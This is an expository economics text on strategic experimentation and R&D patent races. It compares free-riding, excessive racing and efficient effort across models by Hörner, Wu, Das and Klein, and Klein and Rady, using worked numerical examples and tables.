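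The endless-swapping equilibria are less robust, because they need agents who can change what they do at any instant. Heidhues, Rady and Strack (2015), in an earlier article also called *Strategic experimentation with private payoffs*, study the game in separate rounds. When all results are public, equilibrium experimentation stops at the belief where a single agent would stop, even if the agents can coordinate through a mediator. Hörner and colleagues therefore treat endless swapping as a peculiarity of continuous time. Without it, a race with public results and decisive successes never has more experimentation than one agent would do alone.

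### Strategies with a memory

Agents with Markov strategies cannot punish one another for shirking. Hörner and colleagues drop the Markov restriction and let agents respond to the whole history of play. To keep equilibrium well defined, they let agents switch between full effort and none only at regular intervals, and then study what happens as the interval shrinks to zero.

Hörner and colleagues construct equilibria that resemble a threat to stop cooperating. Normally, everyone works as long as the belief is above some low threshold. If an agent rests when it should work, play moves to a punishment phase, in which everyone works only at very high beliefs and so produces little information for the others. A public random draw decides when the punishment ends. All agents use the same strategy, even after one of them has deviated, and Hörner and colleagues prove that a less symmetric equilibrium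 cannot yield a higher total payoff in the limit.

Suppose the threat works perfectly, so that all experimentation would stop if one agent paused. An agent who works for another instant then gets the information from N experiments at the cost of one. The planner makes the same comparison, so the agent makes the planner's choice. Whether such an equilibrium exists depends on the kind of news the project produces.

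If payoffs contain continuous random noise, as in the model of Bolton and Harris, the threat that everyone will refuse to work becomes fully effective as the interval length Δ shrinks to zero. Over a short interval, the belief moves only a little and is about as likely to rise as to fall. Near the planner's cutoff, it almost certainly stays below the single-agent cutoff, where the threat is credible. An agent who shirks for one interval saves income proportional to Δ but risks losing future value of order at least Δ to the power 3/4, which is much larger when Δ is small. Shirking is therefore unprofitable, and the agents can come as close as they like to the planner's outcome.

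When payoffs are noisy, the shortfall comes from the restriction to Markov strategies. Hörner and colleagues find that this is not the case in the race with decisive breakthroughs.

Suppose the agents there plan to work until the belief reaches some threshold q, and consider one agent's choice in the last interval before it does. If nobody succeeds in that interval, the belief falls below q and everybody stops, whether or not the agent shirked. If somebody succeeds, everybody knows the project is good and works on it forever, and no one could credibly threaten to stop. Either way, what the others do next doesn't depend on whether the agent shirked, so they cannot punish shirking.

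Shirking then changes only one thing for the agent, the chance that it has a breakthrough itself. Over a short interval of length Δ this chance is λqΔ, and a breakthrough would raise the agent's value from s to g. The income it gives up by working is worth r(s − gq)Δ. The agent therefore works only if

λq(g − s) ≥ r(s − gq),

which is the condition for a lone agent, and it holds only when q is at least p₁.

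Memory nevertheless helps above p₁. Hörner and colleagues show that agents can discipline one another in earlier rounds even though they cannot do so in the last round. Very close to the single-agent cutoff, the game has two symmetric equilibria in which the agents randomise. The agents can reward or punish each other at higher beliefs by choosing between these equilibria according to past conduct. As the interval between dates shrinks, full effort becomes an equilibrium at all beliefs above p₁.

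The best equilibrium with memory thus eliminates the slowdown but not the early stopping. In the example, both agents work full time until 1/3, and each has a value of 1.177 at the start. The symmetric Markov equilibrium had a loss of 0.045 compared with the planner. About two thirds of that loss comes from the restriction to Markov strategies and disappears when the agents can respond to each other's behavior. The remaining third arises because a breakthrough is decisive.

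The value of 1.177 is not a forecast, because reaching it requires that agents can see when one of them shirks and that they settle on the best of many equilibria. The same freedom that allows this equilibrium also allows much worse ones. In the limit, the worst gives each agent no more than it would have without rivals, 1.125 in the example, so the value in the symmetric Markov equilibrium lies between the two. Hörner and colleagues caution that their results hold only for short intervals and that other ways of dividing time might give different answers.

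In intermediate cases, a success is good news but not conclusive. Efficiency is then possible if a success at the planner's cutoff leaves the belief no higher than the single-agent cutoff, because stopping completely is still a credible punishment after the success. In the five-agent example of Hörner and colleagues, a success at the planner's cutoff raises the belief above the single-agent cutoff. Experimentation in the best equilibrium therefore stops at a belief of about 0.40, between the planner's cutoff of 0.27 and the single-agent cutoff of 0.45.

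In that intermediate case, adding agents lowers the belief at which they stop in the best equilibrium, but it does not when breakthroughs are decisive. In the running example, agents in the best equilibrium stop at a belief of 1/3 regardless of how many join the race, while the planner's stopping belief, 1/(N + 2), falls towards zero as N grows.

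## The case that rivals do too much: racing for a prize that others lose

In the game of Keller and colleagues, one agent's breakthrough does not hurt the others, and every agent is tempted to let the others do the work. But if a patent gives the first successful firm exclusive rights, its success deprives every other firm of its chance at the prize, and no firm counts that loss when it decides how hard to work. Economists first studied this incentive in races where nobody doubts that the innovation is possible.

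### Races in which success is only a matter of time

The standard models come from Loury (1979), Lee and Wilde (1980) and Reinganum (1982). In all three, the race has no memory, so no firm can pull ahead. Hussain's *A R&D Race with Dual Uncertainties* gives the 1970s race for synthetic human insulin as an example of known feasibility. The race had four stages, and the firms believed each was achievable but could not tell how long it would take.

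Suppose the first firm to succeed wins a prize of 10, each firm pays 1 to enter, every entrant then succeeds at rate λ = 1, and the discount rate is r = 1. If N firms enter, the probability that the race is still open at time t, multiplied by the discount factor, is exp(−(1 + N)t). Integrating over time gives each firm an expected discounted prize of 10/(1 + N). Firms enter as long as this is at least 1, so nine enter.

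The firms' joint expected prize is 10N/(1 + N). The Nth firm raises it by 10/[N(N + 1)], because an extra firm only makes success come sooner. Each firm costs 1, so a planner wants a second firm, which adds 1.67, but not a third, which adds 0.83.

| Firms in the race | Expected prize of each | What the last firm adds to the total | Joint gain after entry costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 4.00 |
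| 2 | 3.33 | 1.67 | 4.67 |
| 3 | 2.50 | 0.83 | 4.50 |
| 5 | 1.67 | 0.33 | 3.33 |
| 9 | 1.00 | 0.11 | 0 |

The ninth firm to enter has an expected prize of 1, but only 0.11 of that is new. The other 0.89 comes out of the expected prizes of the eight firms already in the race. Economists call this a common-pool problem, like too many wells drawing on one oil field. Here firms keep entering until they have spent the whole value of the prize on winning it. Consumers gain from getting the innovation earlier, but that could justify nine firms only if the innovation were worth at least 90 to society as a whole, nine times the prize.

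Firms can also put in too much effort after they enter. Suppose two firms compete for a prize of 10. They pay no entry fee, and each chooses its effort k freely, at a running cost of k²/2 until one of them succeeds. A firm with effort k succeeds at the rate k. If v is the profit a firm expects from staying in the race, success gains it 10 − v, so it raises k until its marginal cost, k, equals that gain. Two firms maximising their joint profit would set k equal to 10 − 2v, because one firm's success also deprives the other of v. Each firm's effort is 6.96 in equilibrium and 2.70 under cooperation, and its expected profit is 3.04 in equilibrium and 3.65 under cooperation.

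More rivals make each firm work harder in this race. A lone firm chooses an effort of 3.58, each of two firms chooses 6.96, and each of three chooses 8.09. Lee and Wilde also found that rivalry increases research, as did Reinganum.

These results may depend on how the models turn money into chances of success. *Distributional Competition* (Whitmeyer, 2026) removes most of that structure. Each firm in a winner-take-all patent race chooses a probability distribution over the date of its breakthrough, including the chance that it never has one. It can pick a risky project that may succeed early or a dependable one that will probably take years. The cost is convex and depends on the probability of success by each possible date.

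A firm that brings its breakthrough forward by a day gets the prize a day sooner. If a rival would have succeeded during that day, the firm also wins a prize it would otherwise have lost. A planner counts only the benefit of the earlier date, because the rival would have produced the innovation anyway. With a discount rate of 1 and one rival that succeeds at rate 1, the innovation would still arrive without this firm, but discounting would halve the value of the prize on average. Society therefore gains only half of what the firm wins. With eight such rivals, it gains a ninth.

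Whitmeyer proves that at every date, the chance that a given firm has succeeded is at least as high in equilibrium as under a planner who gives all firms the same distribution of success dates. Competition thus makes breakthroughs come too early even when firms are free to choose their risks. The proof assumes that the prize equals the social value of the innovation, which strengthens the case for excess. It also assumes that the firms' success dates are independent, so firms learn nothing about their own chances from a rival's failure.

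A different objection is that firms may not stay in a losing race. In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues let a firm's chance of success grow with its experience. They assume research would pay for one firm but not for two that both continue to the end. If one firm starts slightly earlier, the other drops out at once, even though its chance of winning would have been almost as good. The follower can foresee that the leader will be the first to reach the level of experience at which it would stay whatever its rival did, so anything the follower spent before then would be wasted. No research is then duplicated. The argument fails if a follower can jump ahead, for instance because the race has several stages or because firms observe each other's research only after a delay.

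This escape is not available when firms in a race are mainly learning whether a shared project is feasible. A year of failure by one firm then lowers every firm's belief in the project equally, and identical firms that see each other's results stay level.

### When nobody knows whether the prize exists

In Malueg and Tsutsui's model, firms do not know how hard the problem is. The race is a differential game, in which firms choose their spending continuously while a state variable, here their shared belief about the difficulty, changes in response. Each firm's spending is a function of the current belief, and each firm considers how its spending will affect everyone's later choices.

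Whether pessimistic firms leave the race or only spend less depends on the form of research costs. If cost rises with the square of effort, the first small amount of research costs almost nothing, so even a very pessimistic firm does a little. Malueg and Tsutsui add a fixed running cost, such as keeping a laboratory open, and a firm that becomes pessimistic enough leaves the race. Hussain notes that firms in their model would never leave without this fixed cost.

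In Malueg and Tsutsui's model, firms tend to work harder at any given belief when they have more rivals. But their greater combined effort also produces failures faster, so the belief falls sooner, which lowers each firm's effort. More rivals therefore need not raise each firm's effort at every date.

Malueg and Tsutsui had to solve most of their model numerically. Hussain works with a simpler version, without the fixed cost, and obtains a formula. Each firm's effort is its belief that the innovation is possible multiplied by the effort it would choose if it were sure:

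k = p × [2(N − 1)/(2N − 1)] × λ × prize × e^(rt).

With λ = 1, a prize of 3 and no discounting, each firm chooses an effort of 2p in a race between two firms and 2.67p in a race between five. At a starting belief of p = 1/2, these efforts are 1 and 1.33. After about 0.13 units of time without a success, the belief has fallen to 0.44 with two firms and 0.33 with five, and each firm's effort is 0.88 in both races. From then on, each firm works less in the five-firm race than in the two-firm race.

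With N = 1, the formula gives zero effort, which is what a firm without rivals would want here. The prize keeps its value however late it comes, and slow research costs less than fast research, so the firm would spread its work over an unlimited time. All the effort in Hussain's race is therefore a response to rivals, and two cooperating firms would choose almost none. The excess is extreme because the planner has no reason to hurry.

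Effort in this model can rise over time because Hussain, like Reinganum, discounts research costs but not the prize. The value of the prize relative to research costs therefore grows by the factor e^(rt). In the long run this growth offsets the firms' increasing pessimism, and each firm's effort settles at r/(Nλ), which is lower when there are more rivals. If the prize were also discounted at the rate r, nothing would offset the pessimism.

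Hussain cites cold fusion as an example of effort that rises and then falls. In 1989 Stanley Pons and Martin Fleischmann, of the University of Utah, announced that they had apparently produced energy by fusion at room temperature. They had not verified the experiment, because they feared that a rival team would announce first. Laboratories rushed to repeat it, most of them failed, and research fell to a low, fairly steady level. Any model with learning would predict the later decline. The early rise is weaker support for Hussain's formula, because it followed an announcement that looked like good news, and in these models the only news before success is bad.

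Doubt about feasibility also keeps firms out. In the earlier entry example, suppose that the prize of 10 exists only with probability 1/2. Each firm's expected prize is now 5/(1 + N), so four firms enter instead of nine. The planner's number falls from two to one, so entry is still four times the efficient level.

### Winner takes all in the running example

A firm that learns from its rivals' failures has a reason to wait, but a winner-take-all prize also gives it a reason to hurry, because a rival may win first. Besanko and Wu (2013), in *The Impact of Market Structure and Learning*, compare competition with cooperation in research where firms learn as they go. In a model by Nicholas Wu (not Besanko's co-author), agents experiment more than a planner would want when a breakthrough harms the losers. The safe option in that model is a separate activity, whereas in Das and Klein's race it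 is another route to the same innovation.

A change to the running example shows how this happens. There are still two agents with λ = r = 1 and a safe income of 1 each. In the original game, the first breakthrough pays 2 at once, and afterwards each agent earns 2 per unit of time. In the modified game, the winner gets 2 at once and then earns 4 per unit of time. The loser gets nothing from then on, not even the safe income, as might happen to a firm whose old product becomes obsolete. The agents' total payoff after a breakthrough is unchanged, so a planner who maximises their joint payoff still stops at a belief of 1/4.

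An agent whose rival has already stopped gains 5 from a breakthrough. It receives 2 at once, and its income rises permanently from 1 to 4, which is worth another 3. One unit of effort costs 1 and brings this gain with probability p, so the agent continues until the belief p falls to 1/5. The planner also counts the rival's loss of its safe income, which is worth 1, so it values the breakthrough at 4.

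An agent whose rival is still working will keep working at lower beliefs. A unit of its own effort and a unit of the rival's have the same chance of a breakthrough and lower the belief equally if they fail. They differ in who bears the cost of 1 and in who wins. Winning instead of losing is worth 2 + 4 = 6, so the agent's own unit is worth 6p − 1 more to it than the rival's. At the belief where both are about to stop, the agent's value equals the safe income, so the net values of the two units add up to zero. Its own unit is therefore worth half of 6p − 1, which is positive as long as the belief is above 1/6.

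Wu proves the general result behind these numbers. In the example, if agents in a symmetric Markov equilibrium never work more at a lower belief than at a higher one, they stop working at a belief between 1/6 and 1/5. Every common cutoff in that range is an equilibrium.

There are many equilibria because each agent's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. Suppose both agents expect work to stop when the belief falls to 0.18. Just above 0.18, the rival is working and the belief is above 1/6, so working is better. Just below, the rival has stopped and the belief is under 1/5, so stopping is better. The same reasoning holds for any other stopping point between 1/6 and 1/5. In this range, an agent works only because its rival does, whereas in the free-riding game a rival's work was a reason to rest. Wu describes the motive as a "fear of missing out".

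The table compares the two ends of the range with the planner's choice, for agents who start at a belief of 1/2.

| Belief at which both stop | Total effort without a success | Time until work stops | Chance of finding a good project | Each agent's value at the start | Each agent's value at a belief of 1/4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 (planner) | 1.10 | 0.55 | 2/3 | 1.192 | 1 |
| 1/5 | 1.39 | 0.69 | 3/4 | 1.188 | 0.987 |
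| 1/6 | 1.61 | 0.80 | 4/5 | 1.179 | 0.965 |

Both agents prefer the equilibrium that stops at 1/5 to any that stops later, and Wu shows that this ranking holds in general. Once the belief falls below 1/4, each agent's value stays below the safe income of 1 until work ends. Both would be better off if they abandoned the project together, but neither can safely do so alone. As the belief falls to the stopping point, the value rises back to the safe income and meets it at a kink. For an agent without rivals, a kink meant that it had chosen the wrong cutoff, but here neither agent can remove the kink by changing its own plan.

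The losses in the table are small. The worst equilibrium lowers each agent's payoff by 0.014 at the start, while free-riding in the symmetric equilibrium of the original game lowered it by 0.045. One reason is that the agents reach 1/4 only two times in three, and the excess work happens late enough for discounting to shrink its effect. The other is that no agent can put in more than one unit of effort, so the agents can race too long but not too fast. In the race with an effort cost of k²/2, where effort had no upper limit, the firms worked more than two and a half times as hard as they would have in cooperation, and each lost about a sixth of its profit as a result.

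The size of the excess also depends on whether the planner counts consumers' gains. Suppose again that consumers gain 1 per unit of time after the first breakthrough. A planner who included this gain would stop at 1/5, so the better of the two equilibria in the table would be efficient, and only equilibria in which work continued longer would involve too much effort.

Agents in this race can sometimes stop at the planner's cutoff of 1/4 if effort is allowed to rise as the belief falls. Wu describes an equilibrium, which exists for some payoffs, in which everyone stops at 1/4 but would start again at lower beliefs. An agent that kept working alone at 1/4 would push the belief down and bring its rival back into the race, so it prefers to stop. This equilibrium is fragile because a small piece of bad news about an abandoned project would send everyone back to work on it. Agents whose belief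 started below 1/4 would also race when a planner would not.

### Using the prize against free-riding

When agents would otherwise wait for one another's results, a reward for the winner may supply just the missing effort without causing too much. Wu gives the example of fishermen who do not know whether a lake holds any fish. They will all learn that it does as soon as one of them catches a fish, so each would like the others to keep trying while he goes home. Wu's remedy is a betting pool in which the first person to catch a fish takes the pot, and everyone gets their stake back if nobody catches anything.

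The original running example shows how large the stake should be. Suppose the two agents agree that whoever makes the first breakthrough receives an amount B from the other. A lone agent that makes the breakthrough then gains 2 at once, extra income worth 1, and B, so it stops when (3 + B)p equals the cost of 1.

- Without a bet, a lone agent stops at 1/3, and the two agents free-ride as before.
- With B = 1, it stops at 1/4, the planner's cutoff. Wu shows that full effort down to this belief is then the only Markov perfect equilibrium.
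- With B = 2, it stops at 1/5. The loser pays 2 for information worth 1 to it, which leaves both agents with the incentives of the winner-take-all race, and with its whole range of equilibria.

The middle case is efficient because the payment exactly cancels what the loser gains from the other's success. A rival's breakthrough leaves the loser better off in the first case and worse off in the last. A prize can therefore offset free-riding, but a prize that is too large makes rivals do too much. Patents are hard to adjust in this way because the law sets their length and scope for many races at once, while the efficient stake depends on what the losers of each race would earn.

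Firms may stop racing for even a valuable patent if they also compete in today's market. Jaske (2023), in *Dynamic Models of Innovation and Learning*, analyses two firms that race for a technology that may be infeasible and must divert resources from their current products to research. A firm that does more research competes less strongly in the current market, so racing has a cost that a separate safe income does not capture. Jaske suggests that this could explain why Polaroid, RCA and Xerox abandoned research on very promising technologies. The model also gives a reason for caution about mergers as a cure for excessive racing. A merger that improves competition in the current market can still do harm overall, because it weakens the firms' incentives to innovate.

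## The case that a symmetric race is efficient

Wu's betting pool leads rivals to work the efficient amount only if the stake is set exactly. In the patent race of Das and Klein, two equally able firms behave efficiently whatever share of the prize goes to the winner. Good and bad news arrive in this race as they do in the game of Keller and colleagues, but a firm that stops experimenting still works towards the innovation.

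Each firm chooses at every moment between two methods of reaching the same breakthrough. The established method succeeds at a known rate λ₀. The innovative method succeeds at a faster rate λ if it is good and never if it is bad, and its quality is the same for both firms. Das and Klein's example is the search for a drug against the brain plaques found in Alzheimer's patients. The established method would raise neurotransmitter levels, as the existing drug donepezil does, and the innovative one would act on the plaques in some other way. The first breakthrough ends the race. The prize is worth 1 in total, and the winner's share is again α. Both methods are free to use, so the firms choose only which method to use and not how much effort to make.

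### The same cutoff for rivals and for a cartel

Let k be one firm's effort on the innovative method, J its rival's, and K = k + J. A cartel that maximises the firms' joint value v solves

rv = 2λ₀(1 − v) + max over K of K{λp[1 − v − (1 − p)v′] − λ₀(1 − v)}.

A single firm with value u solves

ru = λ₀(1 − 2u) + J{λp[1 − α − u − (1 − p)u′] − λ₀(1 − α − u)} + max over k of k{λp[α − u − (1 − p)u′] − λ₀(α − u)}.

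The first term in each equation is the value of both firms using the established method. The other terms give the effect of moving effort to the innovative method, which adds successes at rate λp, gives up the established method's successes at rate λ₀, and lowers the belief when the innovative method fails.

The cartel's bracket can be rewritten as (λp − λ₀)(1 − v) − λp(1 − p)v′. At the belief where the cartel abandons the innovative method, its value curve is flat, so v′ = 0 and only the first part is left. That part is positive when λp exceeds λ₀ and negative when λp is below it, so the cartel switches both firms away from the innovative method at the belief λ₀/λ, which is the myopic cutoff for this race. In the game of Keller and colleagues, a lone agent worked below the myopic cutoff because after a success it would know to keep using the project forever. Here a success ends the race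 and leaves nothing to exploit, so the cartel has no reason to accept a lower chance of success today for the sake of information.

The firm's own bracket has the same form, (λp − λ₀)(α − u) − λp(1 − p)u′. The patent enters only through α − u, the gain from winning now instead of staying in the race. This gain is always positive, because a firm that expects to win half the time has a value below 1/2. A stronger patent increases the loss from choosing the slower method but does not change which method is slower. The firm's wish for an early breakthrough and its wish to be the one who makes it therefore favour the same method at every belief. Das and Klein prove that switching at λ₀/λ is the only Markov perfect equilibrium for every α, and that it minimises the expected time to a breakthrough.

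Firms also have no reason to free-ride. Above the cutoff, a firm that used the established method while its rival tested the innovative one would learn from the rival's failures, but it would be using the slower method in the meantime. It could use what it learned only to switch to the established method at the cutoff, which it will do anyway.

### An example with two equal firms

As in the running example, λ = r = 1 and the starting belief is 1/2. If the established method succeeds at the rate λ₀ = 1/4, both firms use the innovative method until the belief falls to 1/4, which takes 0.55 units of time without a success, and then switch to the established method. The table compares this plan with switching earlier or later.

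| Belief at which both firms switch | Average time to a breakthrough | Joint value at the start |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (at once) | 2.000 | 0.333 |
| 1/3 | 1.798 | 0.392 |
| 1/4 | 1.775 | 0.397 |
| 1/6 | 1.802 | 0.393 |

Suppose the belief has fallen to 0.2 and both firms use the established method, which gives each a value of 1/6. If one firm returned to the innovative method for a moment, its rate of success would fall from 0.25 to 0.2. Each success is worth α − 1/6 to it, so it would lose 0.042 per unit of time if the winner takes everything and 0.017 if the firms share the prize equally. At a belief of 0.3 it would gain the same amounts. The firm would make the same choices at any patent strength between these extremes.

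In the winner-take-all version of the running example, the agents raced past the efficient cutoff because each feared that the other would go on. Here that fear gives them no reason to do so. The rival keeps trying to win whichever method it uses, and below the cutoff the established method is the better way to beat it.

### When one firm is better than the other

Das and Klein call perfectly equal firms a knife-edge case. They take Pfizer's withdrawal from Alzheimer's research in January 2018, while its competitors stayed, as a sign that firms in real races differ. Suppose that a good innovative method succeeds at rate λ₁ for the stronger firm and λ₂ for the weaker one, and that both rates exceed λ₀.

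The stronger firm still switches to the established method at its own myopic cutoff, λ₀/λ₁, both in a cartel and in equilibrium. A cartel switches the weaker firm at a belief above that firm's myopic cutoff, λ₀/λ₂, so that the weaker firm's failures do not cut short the stronger firm's more productive work.

A weaker firm that acts for itself has mixed feelings about discouraging its rival. It loses if the breakthrough comes later, but it gains if the breakthrough is less likely to be the rival's. The stronger the patent, the more the second effect matters, so the weaker firm's cutoff falls as α rises. If the firms share the prize equally, the weaker firm does what the cartel would want. With any stronger patent, it keeps to the innovative method for too long. At

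α = (r + λ₀)/(r + 2λ₀)

the two effects cancel and it switches exactly at its myopic cutoff. Above that strength it continues even though the established method has become its faster route, because its failures help to push the rival off the innovative method.

In the example, let the weaker firm's rate be 0.8 while the stronger firm's remains 1. The stronger firm always switches at 1/4.

| Winner's share α | Belief at which the weaker firm switches | Average time to a breakthrough | Joint value at the start |
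|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (also the cartel's choice) | 0.411 | 1.798 | 0.388 |
| 5/6 | 0.313 | 1.812 | 0.386 |
| 1 | 0.304 | 1.814 | 0.386 |

The weaker firm's cutoff is very sensitive to small differences in ability. If its rate were 0.99, the cartel's cutoff for it would be about 0.28 instead of 0.25. Still, a winner-take-all patent reduces the firms' joint value by less than 1 per cent, because choosing the wrong method delays the breakthrough but doesn't prevent it.

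Das and Klein conclude that an intermediate patent, α = 5/6 in this example, minimizes the expected time to a breakthrough, because each firm then always uses whichever method is faster for it at that moment. They keep this result in the version published in the *International Economic Review* in 2024, and suggest it as a possible reason why research can become less productive as patents become stronger.

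The example does not support the claim that weak patents slow innovation by causing too little duplication. A patent of 5/6 gives the highest chance of success in the next instant, but the average wait also depends on what happens afterwards. At the weaker firm's myopic cutoff, 0.3125, its two methods are equally likely to succeed in the next instant. A failure with the established method leaves the belief unchanged, while a failure with the innovative method lowers it and worsens the stronger firm's prospects. The established method is therefore quicker on average, by the same reasoning that leads the cartel to move the weaker firm early. The shortest average wait in the example, 1.792, comes from never letting the weaker firm use the innovative method at beliefs below 0.51. Strengthening the patent always moves the weaker firm further from that plan and lengthens the wait. The finding that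 patents cause too much duplication among unequal firms still holds.

### Rivals with opposite projects

In Das and Klein's model, both firms' success depends on the same unknown, so one firm's failure discourages both. *Negatively Correlated Bandits* (Klein and Rady, 2010) studies two agents whose projects are of opposite type. For example, one drug company might assume that a virus causes a disease, while another assumes that a bacterium does. If exactly one of them is right, each failure by one company makes the other more hopeful.

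Apart from this, the game is that of Keller and colleagues, with a safe option and no rivalry over payoffs. Let p be the probability that agent 1 has the good project, so that agent 2's chance is 1 − p. With efforts k₁ and k₂, and no success,

dp = λ(k₂ − k₁)p(1 − p) dt.

If both work full time, their failures cancel out and the belief stands still until one of them succeeds.

With g = 2 and s = 1, as in the running example, the lone-agent cutoff is 1/3 and the myopic cutoff is 1/2. The planner has both agents work while p is between 0.4 and 0.6, and only the one with the more promising project outside that range. In equilibrium, each agent works only if its own project has at least a 1/2 chance of being the good one. Neither works below its myopic cutoff while the other is working, because the belief does not move when both work and an agent's own work gives it no information it could use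 before the first success.

Suppose the starting belief is p = 0.45. The planner would put both agents to work at once, and they would learn the truth after one unit of time on average. In equilibrium, agent 2 works alone for up to 0.20 units of time. If it has not succeeded by then, the belief reaches 1/2 and agent 1 joins in. The average time to learn the truth rises to 1.09. If the starting belief is exactly 1/2, both agents work from the beginning and the equilibrium is efficient.

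Free-riding can therefore delay the answer but cannot prevent it. Two agents with opposite projects can never both be very pessimistic about their own. When the lone-agent cutoff is below 1/2, at least one of them is always willing to work if the other does not, so they never both stop and they learn the truth with certainty. Two rivals who share a project in the symmetric Markov equilibrium miss half of the good ones if they start with a belief of 1/2.

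If a good project is less valuable, so that the lone-agent cutoff is above 1/2, both agents stop at some beliefs. In the example this happens when g is below 1.5. Each agent then behaves as if it were alone, which is what the planner would want. Klein and Rady prove that in every Markov perfect equilibrium the chance of eventually learning the truth is the same as under the planner, except at the boundary value, where more than one outcome is efficient. In the slower cases, there is always an equilibrium whose expected delay is less than a third of the planner's expected time. They also calculated payoffs for a wide grid of parameters and always found an equilibrium that achieves more than 86 per cent of the planner's gain over the safe income.

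This result extends to the case where both projects may be bad. For example, a genetic defect might cause the disease, and then both companies are wrong. Each company's failure then raises the other's hopes less, because it also makes it more likely that neither will succeed, and learning may stop before anyone knows the answer. Klein and Rady construct an equilibrium here in which the probability of learning the truth again matches the planner's. They suggest that adversarial arrangements, such as a lawsuit in which each side looks for evidence in its own favour, suit a society that cares most about uncovering the truth.

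### Choosing where to search

Klein and Rady fix each agent's project in advance. When rivals can choose between the projects, both may crowd into one. Chatterjee and Evans (2004), in *Rivals' Search for Buried Treasure*, analyse a race in which two firms observe each other's past choices and each choose one of two projects in every period. Only one project can lead to the innovation, and the first firm to succeed takes the prize. They find that equilibrium is efficient if the projects differ only in their chance of being the right one. The reason resembles that in Das and Klein's race: if a year's work costs the same on either project, choosing the one more likely to succeed now also brings success soonest.

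When the projects differ in some other way, such as cost, Chatterjee and Evans find that there may be too much or too little duplication. According to Das and Klein, the direction of the error depends on the firms' initial belief. A cost difference separates a firm's interest from the pair's, because the firm may prefer a project that is cheap for it when the pair would be better off if one of them took on the expensive one.

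In *Strategic Learning in Teams*, Klein (2010) gives both agents access to both opposite projects and a safe option, with no rivalry over a prize. The efficient plan is then an equilibrium if and only if the stakes are high enough, because a valuable enough discovery removes the temptation to collect the safe income while the other agent searches.

Efficiency is harder to achieve when the players also decide how much to search. In *Treasure game*, a working paper on a prize hidden on an island, each player chooses how much unsearched land to cover in each period, at a cost proportional to the area. If only one player finds the prize, that player wins it. On small islands the players search too much because each tries to find the prize first, and on large islands they free-ride. With three or more players, a larger island can take less time to search.

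### What the efficient result assumes

Players in the island game can save money by searching less, whereas firms in Das and Klein's race have fixed resources that they cannot save. When firms can save, patent strength matters again, even between equal firms. Suppose each of the two equal firms must pay 0.15 per unit of time to keep its laboratory open. Once both have turned to the established method, each has a value of (0.25 − 0.15)/1.5 = 0.067. If the firms share the prize equally, a firm that closes its laboratory and waits for its rival to succeed has a value of 0.25 × 0.5/1.25 = 0.1. It therefore prefers to close, although this lowers the pair's joint value from 0.133 to 0.08. Under a winner-take-all patent, a firm that closed would get nothing, so both stay open, as a cartel would want.

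Das and Klein's summary of *Free Riding and Duplication in R&D*, a 2018 working paper by Wong, suggests the same conclusion. In Wong's model, a firm that leaves the race cannot return, and the quality of each firm's technology is independent of the other's, so a firm learns nothing from its rival's failures. Without patents, the firms experiment too little. If they start with different chances of success and the winner takes all, they experiment too much. Weaker patents can then raise their joint payoff, but no patent strength gives the cartel's outcome, because either the more pessimistic firm leaves too late or the more optimistic one leaves too soon. In Das and Klein's race, the firms' joint payoff is highest with no patent, since neither firm can save anything by leaving the work to the other.

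In Das and Klein's race, success is almost certain to come eventually, so the firms' choices affect when the prize arrives and who wins it, but not whether there is a prize. The loser also keeps any income it had before the race, whereas in Wu's model efficiency depends on what the losers are left with.

Both firms also immediately see which method the other is using and whether it has worked. Otherwise their beliefs would diverge and they would not reach the cutoff together. In the innovation race of Klein, Marlats and Menager (2026), even a lag between doing the work and learning its result makes equilibrium inefficient. The first success must also end the race. In Kim and Poggi's *Strategic Concealment in Innovation Races* (2025), firms divide fixed resources between an old method and research into a faster one, and a firm that finds the faster method may keep it secret because finding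 it does not end the race.

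## What a success does to the losers

Wu generalizes Keller and colleagues' game and shows that free-riding, overwork and efficient effort can all occur, depending on how the losers fare after a rival's breakthrough. The game is unchanged until the first breakthrough. The winner then receives an immediate sum R_w, followed by an income of π_w per unit of time, while each loser receives R_l and then π_l. The group's total immediate sum, R, and total income, Π, are the same whoever wins. Wu assumes that Π is greater than Ns, so a breakthrough makes the group as a whole better off, and that π_w is greater than s. In the original game, the winner's immediate sum is h, the losers' is zero, and everyone's income afterwards is g.

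### Three stopping beliefs

It is convenient to compare winning and losing with the safe income that an agent could otherwise have for ever:

G_w = R_w + (π_w − s)/r

G_l = R_l + (π_l − s)/r

G_w is an agent's gain from making the breakthrough itself. G_l is its gain when a rival makes it, which is negative if the rival's success leaves the agent worse off than the safe option would. The group's total gain is G = G_w + (N − 1)G_l.

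A planner counts the whole group's gain and, as before, stops at the belief s/(λG). An agent whose rivals have stopped for good counts only its own gain and stops at s/(λG_w).

For an agent whose rivals are still at work, a unit of its own effort differs from a unit of a rival's only in who bears the cost and who wins, as in the winner-take-all race. Its own unit is therefore worth λp(G_w − G_l) − s more to it than a rival's. As in the free-riding game, a rival's unit is worth (u − s)/J to an agent that rests. Adding the difference gives the worth of its own unit, which is positive when the agent's value u lies above the line

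u = s + J[s − λp(G_w − G_l)].

This is the dividing line between working and resting from the free-riding game, now with any payoffs for winner and losers. Each J has its own line, but all the lines pass through the value s at the belief s/[λ(G_w − G_l)], where the square bracket is zero. Below this crossing belief, more work by rivals raises the line and gives the agent more reason to rest. Above it, more work by rivals lowers the line, and the agent may prefer to work even if its value is below the safe income. In Keller and colleagues' game, the crossing belief is the myopic cutoff s/g.

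Since G_w = G − (N − 1)G_l, the three beliefs differ only in how many times they subtract the loser's gain:

- the planner stops at s/(λG);
- an agent whose rivals have stopped gives up at s/(λ[G − (N − 1)G_l]);
- the lines cross at s/(λ[G − N·G_l]).

The lone agent's belief lies between the planner's belief and the crossing belief. The planner's belief is the lowest of the three if a rival's success helps the losers and the highest if it harms them. All three are equal when G_l is zero.

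In the running example, the winner immediately gets 2, and the two agents together earn 4 per unit of time after the breakthrough. The table shows three ways to divide this income.

| Loser's income | Winner's income | G_w | G_l | Planner stops | Lone agent stops | Lines cross | Symmetric equilibrium stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/2 | at 1/3, after slowing down |
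| 1 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | at 1/4, at full effort |
| 0 | 4 | 5 | −1 | 1/4 | 1/5 | 1/6 | between 1/6 and 1/5 |

The top row is the original free-riding game, and the bottom row is the race in which the loser is ruined. The planner stops at 1/4 in every row because the group's total gain is always 4.

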